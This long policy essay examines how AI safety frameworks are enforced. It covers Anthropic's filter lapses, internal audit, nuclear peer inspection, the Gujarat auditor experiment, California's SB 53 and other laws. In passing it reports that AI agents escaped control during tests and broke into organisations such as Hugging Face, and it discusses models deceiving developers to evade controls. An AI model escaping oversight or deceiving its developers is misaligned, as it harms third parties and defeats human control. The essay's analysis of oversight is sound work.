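Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by changing the rule. It had respectable reasons. According to the policy's change log, for instance, the three-month cycle had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. But a company that relaxes a rule after breaking it will comply next time without doing anything differently. Only the fourth lapse, the weak tests, led staff to change what they did.

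A later lapse was much larger. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used its models for eleven months with the bioweapon filters switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the total at 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day. According to a report carried by Webull, the safeguards were required, and Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. The company also acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

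Anthropic had an owner for this rule, a procedure for reporting breaches and executives with the power to act, but it didn't know that the filters were off. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that after finding the gap, Anthropic had to revise for the worse the danger rating it had given weapons of this kind in its February risk report. The people who approved the February report could have followed every step of the procedure and still reached the wrong answer, because nobody had checked that a safeguard on paper was running.

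Anthropic told the public, which counts in its favour. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Disclosure about the filters was only partly voluntary, because the policy requires each risk report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. The requirement seems to have worked. It also makes Anthropic look worse than a company that has never published a list of such departures, even though that company may not have looked for any.

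A published record can still leave out information readers need. After its models broke into three organisations during tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Rep. Casar's congressional office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully explained which models, dates and kinds of test those runs covered, or whether it could now rule out other incidents. Outsiders also can't judge how thorough the review was unless they know how many runs there were in total.

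### Three lines, and an auditor for the third

Banks have long used the "three lines" model to look for safeguards that exist only on paper. The first line is the people who run a business, who are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who set standards and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

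At Anthropic, the engineers who run the filters would be the first line and the responsible scaling officer's staff would be the second. An internal auditor would use a contractor's account to ask the model a forbidden question and check whether the filters blocked it. If someone had run this test every quarter, the gap probably would not have lasted eleven months.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, describes how AI companies could adopt the model. Schuett argues for the third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He notes that a company's ways of managing risk can fail without anyone noticing. Directors are especially likely to miss such failures because most of what they know comes from the managers they are supposed to oversee. Auditors who report to the board give directors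 a second source of information, and give employees somebody outside their chain of command to approach with concerns.

Schuett also recognised that audits slow people down, that senior managers can win over the auditors, and that an auditor who does not understand how models fail will miss important failures. There is also little good evidence that the three lines model reduces risk, and many banks had adopted some version of it before the 2008 financial crisis.

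AI companies have made little use of internal audit. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded did not mention it. Anthropic's policy commits the company to a regular "internal review" of how it implements the policy, but does not specify who will carry out the review or to whom they will report. Anthropic has used something closer to an auditor for particular documents. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) describes an internal Stress-Testing Team that saw the full text, including the parts withheld from the public, and whose criticism led to changes. However, the team was reviewing the report's argument, which is different from checking that safeguards such as filters are running.

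Companies outside technology may find it easier to add an audit function. Ten of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said AI reviews worked best when they fitted into the organisation's existing processes, and those in finance already had suitable ones. A young AI company would have to create them while growing very fast.

### Can an employee be independent?

An obvious objection to internal review is that the reviewers work for the company. Their salaries and often their shares depend on it, and their friends may be on the launch team. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) repeats a question other researchers have asked: "who will audit internal auditors?" Internal audits also do little to reassure the public, because companies rarely publish the results (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

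Independent researchers and journalists, by contrast, typically examine a system after its release, with little access to the model or its data, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Verma and colleagues add that an audit after release can delay repairs while the harm spreads. Larkfield's reviewer can object before release, but an outside researcher can start work only when criminals can also use the system.

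Under Anthropic's policy, when an outside review of a risk report takes place, the reviewers see the report only after the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have approved it. They receive it within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards getting the full outside review before the board and the trust finish their own reviews.

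Late criticism can still be valuable. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR drew on non-public material and said that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. An employee might have reached the same view but would have found it harder to publish.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the law should give outsiders better access. This would solve part of the problem, but few outsiders would be involved before a launch. A company can also make its insiders more independent. The board can appoint and dismiss the head of audit, set the auditors' pay without reference to launches, and meet them without the chief executive present. The auditors would still be employees, but the chief executive would lose the easiest means of punishing them.

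A recent study of AI accidents appears to strongly support relying on insiders. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents since 2020 from a public database for evidence that the organisations had followed rules on what to do after releasing an AI system. The organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents, while journalists, users, regulators and others had found the other 456.

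Of the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves, 21 (87.5%) showed at least partial compliance with the European Union's requirement to monitor AI systems in use, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). The gap was narrower under NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, where the figures were 95.8% and 58.1%.

The comparison is much weaker than it looks. Mumtaz and colleagues point out that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses problems that companies find and fix quietly. A more basic problem is that when a company's monitoring caught an incident, the study counted that as one sign that the company complied with the monitoring requirement. A large part of the gap may therefore be true by definition.

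The word "compliance" also gives critics of these organisations more support than the evidence does. The European law dates from 2024, so it could not have bound anyone in 2020, and the ratings came from an automated search of incident reports for words such as "monitoring". The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents also has a weakness, because incidents usually enter a public database after an outsider has noticed them. The study is a fair reason to ask whether a company would discover its own failures, but it can't show how many more the company would discover with better monitoring.

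### Inspectors from rival power stations

An industry can also inspect itself. Owners of American nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with the industry's standards, and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

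These inspectors come from outside the plant but know the work as well as the people they inspect, so they avoid some weaknesses of both internal reviewers and academic researchers. They can also see almost everything, partly because the institute keeps its reports confidential.

The institute's ratings are confidential, but they carry force because the institute shows them to the industry's chief executives, who care most about one another's opinion. At an annual meeting, they see how each company's plants rate, by name. The industry's mutual insurer also requires membership in the institute and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poorly run plant pays more.

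The institute has a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can shut one down. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes how peer pressure had more force at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania once the commission had acted. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and its top executives soon left.

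American nuclear plants became much more reliable in the decades after 1979, but the commission tightened its own rules in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed. Both bodies missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors from both bodies visited the plant.

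AI companies would find this arrangement hard to copy. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing a visiting engineer how the plant worked. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth a lot of money. Utilities also believed that another meltdown anywhere could close them all, which gave the best-run companies a reason to care how safely the others operated. AI companies say something similar about catastrophic risk, but none has yet lost its licence to operate because of a competitor's accident. Insurers would also find it difficult to set premiums without a long record of AI accidents.

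### Does self-regulation need the law behind it?

The nuclear example covers a single industry, as does Responsible Care, which turned out badly. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) uses a much larger sample. It examines American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves, and assesses which plants kept the promise by how well they complied afterwards.

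Plants were more likely to follow through on promises to regulate themselves if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because regular inspection makes neglect risky for every plant in the industry, while a plant that promises to reform only to avoid an imminent penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed. Self-regulation worked worst where the public most needed it, since plants with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

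Short and Toffel could not assign inspectors to plants at random, and regulators may watch some plants more closely for reasons that also affect how those plants behave. Still, Short and Toffel's results fit the nuclear case and the pattern among the review boards, where only boards in industries with regulators had the power to refuse.

The AI companies meet one of the two conditions fairly well, since most of them made their promises without an immediate threat of punishment. They do not meet the other, because although California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, it has no inspectors who routinely visit AI laboratories the way federal inspectors visit every nuclear plant in the state.

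## What helps when rules exist but are not followed?

California can fine an AI company for breaking its own framework, but someone has to discover the breach first. Companies usually hire an auditor to look for breaches, and an auditor who wants more work from the same client has an incentive to be lenient. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of removing that incentive.

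### Auditors who do not depend on the client

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

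The team worked with the regulator and randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
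- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Engineers also re-measured some factories under the old system. For one pollutant, particles in boiler smoke, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit and put 73% of them in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% above the limit.

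Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come from using more honest firms.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. This result is less secure because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group contributed a lot to it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

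Only the dirtiest factories cleaned up, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better auditing therefore changed what factories did only where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty.

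The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

An AI version of the Gujarat scheme might have companies pay into a fund, an outside body assign the evaluators, and a second team rerun one test in five. Rerunning a test should be easier than re-measuring smoke, since the second team can use the same model. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, while AI has a handful of developers and few qualified evaluators. An evaluator may therefore hope for a contract or a job from one of the developers, even when the fund pays for the audit. The Pentagon's certification scheme,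 now suspended, had a more basic conflict of interest, because contractors chose and paid their assessors.

### What California's law requires

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also:

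- publish, by the time they release a new model, a summary of the risk assessments they made under the framework, the results, and how far outsiders took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger;
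- avoid materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable.

According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a company that does not follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

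The law makes breaking a voluntary promise a state offence, but it does little to help the state detect broken promises. An earlier draft would have done more. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines the August 2025 version of the bill, which had a section on independent third-party audits. In the enacted law, the section with that number instead requires a state department to review the law's definitions. An analysis for the California Legislature lists other late changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

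That leaves employees as the main source of information. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, a developer may not use a policy or contract to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general or a federal authority, or retaliate against one who does. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so they are well placed to notice a skipped test. AI companies also rely on contractors for some of this work, but the late changes removed protection for contractors.

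An employee at an AI company also has less to gain from reporting a violation than MORSECORP's head of security, who brought his own case and received a share of the settlement. SB 53 allows neither, so the employee can only report it and hope the attorney general acts.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and outsiders could partly check the claim. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law. In the framework, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assign each risk a tier from one to three, with different safeguards for each tier.

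OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three safety reports gives a tier for any of the four risks.

OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework and rated Astra Critical for hacking.

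OpenAI could have broken the law in two ways. If it never assigned the tiers, it did not follow its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have followed the framework and still failed to publish the results of its assessments, which the law separately requires. Only OpenAI's internal records would show which happened.

OpenAI's best defence is that the law requires summaries of assessments, does not mention tiers, and allows a company to put the summaries in its ordinary safety report. A reader who knows that Astra is Critical for hacking already knows roughly what a cyber tier would have added. The same may be true of biological and chemical weapons, which the older framework also covers.

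That defence does not work for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk, so OpenAI has no substitute result to point to. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model evading its developer's control. Unless OpenAI assessed this risk somewhere else and published a summary, it looks like OpenAI broke a rule. The manipulation tier is less clearly enforceable, because manipulation is not on SB 53's list of catastrophic risks. OpenAI could argue that the state cannot enforce this part of its framework.

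The maximum penalty is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does. Gallagher has compared the law's maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion, and $12 million is less than 0.002% of that. A fine of this size might still be enough in this case, because OpenAI saves little by not assigning and publishing a tier.

### California's case against OpenAI

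Since then, the state's public action has concerned break-ins by OpenAI's models rather than the missing tiers. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. However, the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices, so prosecutors can use it to enforce other statutes.

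The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its riskiest experiments under strict control and constant oversight. But according to the complaint, OpenAI for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The California Attorney General also claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state can produce a policy that required better isolation or monitoring of these tests, the July accident was at least partly a case of OpenAI breaking a rule that its published framework did not show.

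OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that OpenAI pointed to its stronger safeguards and its published technical and independent reports. This response may be a good argument about fairness, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

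California wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can also count misleading statements separately, which is how California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants. An order requiring better monitoring might still matter more than the money. No court has ruled on the claims.

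The investigation before the lawsuit showed that verification is hard even for a prosecutor. OpenAI disclosed the figure of 80, which the public would probably not have learned otherwise. But the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with published material and redacted messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said the full scale of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Unlike the Pentagon's inspector general, who could send auditors into a server room, Bonta may have to wait for a judge to order OpenAI to produce its logs.

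Private groups are also suing under the same law. Days earlier, four non-profits filed Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Such groups don't need the attorney general's permission, but they can't collect SB 53's penalties. California law also requires them to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for a group whose complaint is that a company endangered everybody.

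### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers and be responsible for questioning them before a scandal occurs.

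Illinois SB 315 provides for yearly outside audits starting in 2028, a measure that California dropped. The Gujarat experiment suggests that their value will depend heavily on who chooses the auditors, who pays them, and whether anyone repeats part of their work.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice can use it to show that they meet their legal duties, so a breach of the code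 can raise questions about whether they are complying with the law.

### Routes without a new law

A 1914 law allows the Federal Trade Commission to act against deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which are public promises similar to safety frameworks.

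The theory works best when a company claims to do something specific but doesn't. If Larkfield advertises that every model passes through its hacking filter and then releases one that didn't, the deception is fairly clear. A case against xAI would be harder, because it published both its limit on dishonesty and the score that exceeded it, and could argue that it misled nobody. The commission would also have to show that the limit mattered to buyers of a coding model.

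Penalties under this theory tend to come late because the commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order. On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An inquiry lets the commission demand records, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law.

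The White House accord of 29 September 2026 deals more directly with verification. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The 2023 White House commitments did not include an outside auditor. The new accord is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could still get into legal trouble if it falsely claimed in public to have passed an audit.

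Embedded evaluators would be outsiders who work inside a company and see its systems before release. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This could solve the timing problem most outside researchers face, but it may also create closer ties between the evaluators and the people they are checking. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which probably applies to AI. If so, somebody other than the company should choose the evaluators and rotate them out when their assignments end.

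The evaluators also need permission to publish without interference, because an evaluator who can report only to the chief executive has little more power than an employee. None of the frameworks that SaferAI graded included a commitment to allow this.

Congress may make some of these promises legally binding. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some legislators have proposed a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

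| Remedy | Position in December 2026 | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The attorney general, after a complaint or investigation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits due from 2028 | An outside auditor, yearly |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers began in August 2026 | The Commission or experts it appoints |
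| Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry, confirmed on 30 September 2026 | The commission's staff |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | An outside auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 | Outsiders working inside the company |

### Which remedy fits which breach?

xAI's breach was already public, so an audit would have added almost nothing and no whistleblower was needed, but the company faced no consequence. It released the model in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The same release today could cost xAI up to $1 million, and perhaps much more in Europe if it also broke the company's duties there.

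Anthropic did not know that the bioweapon filters were off on its contractor accounts, so a larger fine alone would probably have done little to fix the problem. Regular outside tests could have found the gap. A contractor might also have noticed it, but SB 53 would not have protected a contractor who reported it.

Larkfield, which released its model knowing that its filter was not ready, needs several remedies at once. An embedded evaluator could see the test score and the missing filter on the Friday before the launch, but would need to reach somebody who can stop the release, because the fine alone is too small to deter Larkfield. An engineer could safely warn the attorney general, but a penalty case takes months and the launch is on Monday.

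If Larkfield's framework had covered only biological weapons, none of these measures would have enforced a limit on hacking, because there would have been no rule to audit against or to penalise Larkfield for breaking. An embedded evaluator could still have warned that the model was dangerous, but not that Larkfield was about to break a promise.

Two of the legal tools go slightly beyond enforcing existing rules. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a serious enough danger to the public, even if the company has broken no rule, and California's nuisance claim against OpenAI does not depend on what OpenAI wrote in its framework. Neither specifies in advance how engineers should isolate a test.

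SB 53's reporting rule has a similar gap. Most of its categories of critical incident cover only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic damage, partly because legislators narrowed them late. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception had materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and it had happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the attack, OpenAI asked the state to require companies to monitor for serious incidents while training and evaluating their models. If California adds that duty, the attorney general will be able to enforce it.

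## What helps when rules are missing, vague or easily rewritten?

Enforcing SB 53 does little good when a company has committed to little in its framework, so some reformers want to change what the rules contain, who writes them, and how easily a company can weaken them.

### What every framework could have to contain

METR's (2025) template for frameworks under the EU's Code of Practice shows one possible minimum. The company defines risk tiers, lists the safeguards it must have at each tier, explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and estimates when its models may reach the higher tiers.

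Anthropic (2026) proposed a looser minimum for federal law in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A company would have to say which models its framework covers, how it tests for each major risk and what safeguards it applies, which officer is responsible, and how it changes the framework. Larkfield could meet most of this by writing that it tests for hacking "as appropriate" and applies "suitable" filters. METR's template would at least require Larkfield to say which filter goes with each tier.

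OpenAI's framework for complying with the law shows why tiers alone are not enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three tiers of hacking ability but does not list the safeguards that each one requires. If the remaining risks exceed "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI decides what is acceptable and what is sufficient, so an outsider could hardly ever show that it had broken this rule. For hacking, a version that an outsider could check might read:

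> Before OpenAI releases a model, an outside evaluator will run a fixed set of hacking tasks. If the model completes more than 20% of them, OpenAI will not release it until a second evaluator has spent 100 hours trying to bypass the filter and succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. The evaluators will publish both results by the day of release.

The numbers are only illustrations. On the day of release, anyone could check whether the results had been published and whether they were within the limits. A law could require every framework to name a test, a result that triggers action, a safeguard with a measurable standard, and a publication date, without setting the numbers itself.

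A good framework would keep both the precise clause and OpenAI's wording, because the precise clause covers only the dangers that the test measures, while OpenAI's wording covers any danger that OpenAI notices. The evaluators would have to keep their tasks secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train models to pass the test.

Lawmakers often leave definitions until later, which can make a rule unusable for years. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the incidents companies must report still had no settled definition.

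### Rules written by somebody else

Gallagher suggests choosing the numbers the way the United States sets accounting rules. Companies that sell shares to the public follow standards written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body, rather than writing their own. The board publishes a draft of each standard, takes comments and votes on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board and can punish companies that break its standards. Board members must give up their previous jobs, and since 2002 public companies have had to pay a fee towards the board's costs, so they can't withdraw funding when they dislike a standard.

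Companies can still lobby the board that sets their accounting rules. In 1993 the board proposed that companies should count share options for staff as an expense, which would have cut many companies' reported profits. Companies protested, the US Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan, and the board backed down in 1994. It did not impose the rule until 2004.

An AI standards board would probably face as much pressure as an accounting board, with a weaker basis for its decisions. Accountants can measure in dollars, but there is no common unit for how dangerous a model is. Many of the people who know most about testing models work for the companies that make them, and often own shares in those companies. The board would lack expertise without these people, but if it hired them, it would need strict rules on shareholdings and on returning to the industry. A ten-year delay would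 also matter far more in AI than it did in accounting.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that the government set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which could be for-profit or non-profit, and obey its rules. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds that the government could authorise the private regulators to collect fines or impose requirements.

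Suppose the government bans public models from giving a novice substantial help with breaking into a hospital's network. One licensed regulator might require Larkfield to install filters, while another might let it check its customers' identities and monitor them closely instead. Larkfield could choose the cheaper or less disruptive method, and the government would withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients kept failing to meet the standard. Officials would not have to keep up with every change in filter design.

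Larkfield might also choose the regulator that demands the least of it. Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators should not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because the government sets the required level for all of them and checks that they reach it. This works only if the government can measure the outcome. It could count successful attempts to get round a filter, but it can't wait to see which regulator's clients cause a catastrophe. Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the government-recognised agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

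There may also be too few AI companies to support such a market. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models the incentives in regulatory markets, asks whether start-up regulators could survive or avoid being bought by AI companies. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, a regulator that lost one client could lose much of its income. Random assignment and payment from a central fund, which made Gujarat's auditors more honest, would help here but would also remove most of the competition that the proposal relies on.

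### Making rules harder to weaken

Better rules would help little if a company could replace them the week before a launch. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how companies change their frameworks and what they tell readers about the changes. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced each commitment from the old text to the new one across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

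The companies had published an account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, for eight of the pairs. These accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes, including new commitments. In about half of those cases the account mentioned the general kind of commitment, and in the rest it did not indicate the change at all. The accounts failed to identify weakened commitments more often (70%) than strengthened ones (52%).

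Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. A later version removed the example and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". When it announced that version, the company said it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's model, for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. Coding by other versions of Claude often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had identified a change clearly or only partly, but matched it much more closely in finding that most changes were weakenings. Some of those weakenings may have been sensible, since Zhu did not judge whether the old rules were good.

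Existing rules mostly require companies to explain a change after making it:

| Rule | Notice before the change | Published reasons | Outside consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None | A justification within 30 days of a material change | None |
| EU Code of Practice | None; the EU's AI Office must get each update within five business days | A changelog saying how and why the framework changed, for the AI Office | None |
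| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | None; it may publish on the day the change takes effect | A record of the differences | None; the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | None | A changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update | None; the foundation's safety committee sees material updates "for oversight" |

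Companies may not be meeting even these duties. xAI's June 2026 framework dropped the company's limit on dishonest answers. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the framework and found no explanation from xAI for them. xAI seems to have broken SB 53, unless it published its reasons somewhere Zhu missed or was too small for the duty to apply.

A company can also explain its reasons at length without telling readers what it changed. Anthropic explained in detail why it was loosening its policy in February 2026, but by Zhu's count it did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, it never mentioned that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would meet much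 of this requirement with little work. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the large one in February.

Outsiders could learn from a list of changes that a company had weakened a rule, but the list wouldn't delay the change. Larkfield raised its hacking threshold from 20% to 50% in February, which left it free to release its model in March. If it had been required to give 90 days' notice, the 20% threshold would have applied until May, and the March release would have broken a rule. The notice period should apply only when a company weakens a rule, so that it can still tighten one at once. There should be an exception for weakening a rule because a test turns out to be faulty.

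On 14 May 2025, shortly before it switched on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from many people using a model without safeguards. That may be right, but if the change had required a notice period, outsiders could have tested the argument before the company relied on it.

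Requiring outside consent before a company weakens its safety rules would be a stronger limit. Anthropic could change its policy so that its financially independent Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve such changes, instead of only being consulted about them.

### Binding competitors together

A company that can't easily weaken its rules may fall behind one that has none. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its pledge to pause. It now makes some promises that depend on its competitors, covering models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards, and delay if necessary.

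Neither promise applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is the case that originally worried Anthropic. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but does not promise to. The old policy also allowed for competitors' behavior, but GovAI points out that it started with demanding safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if others did not match them. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs. If every company took the new approach, each could wait for the others to strengthen their safeguards first.

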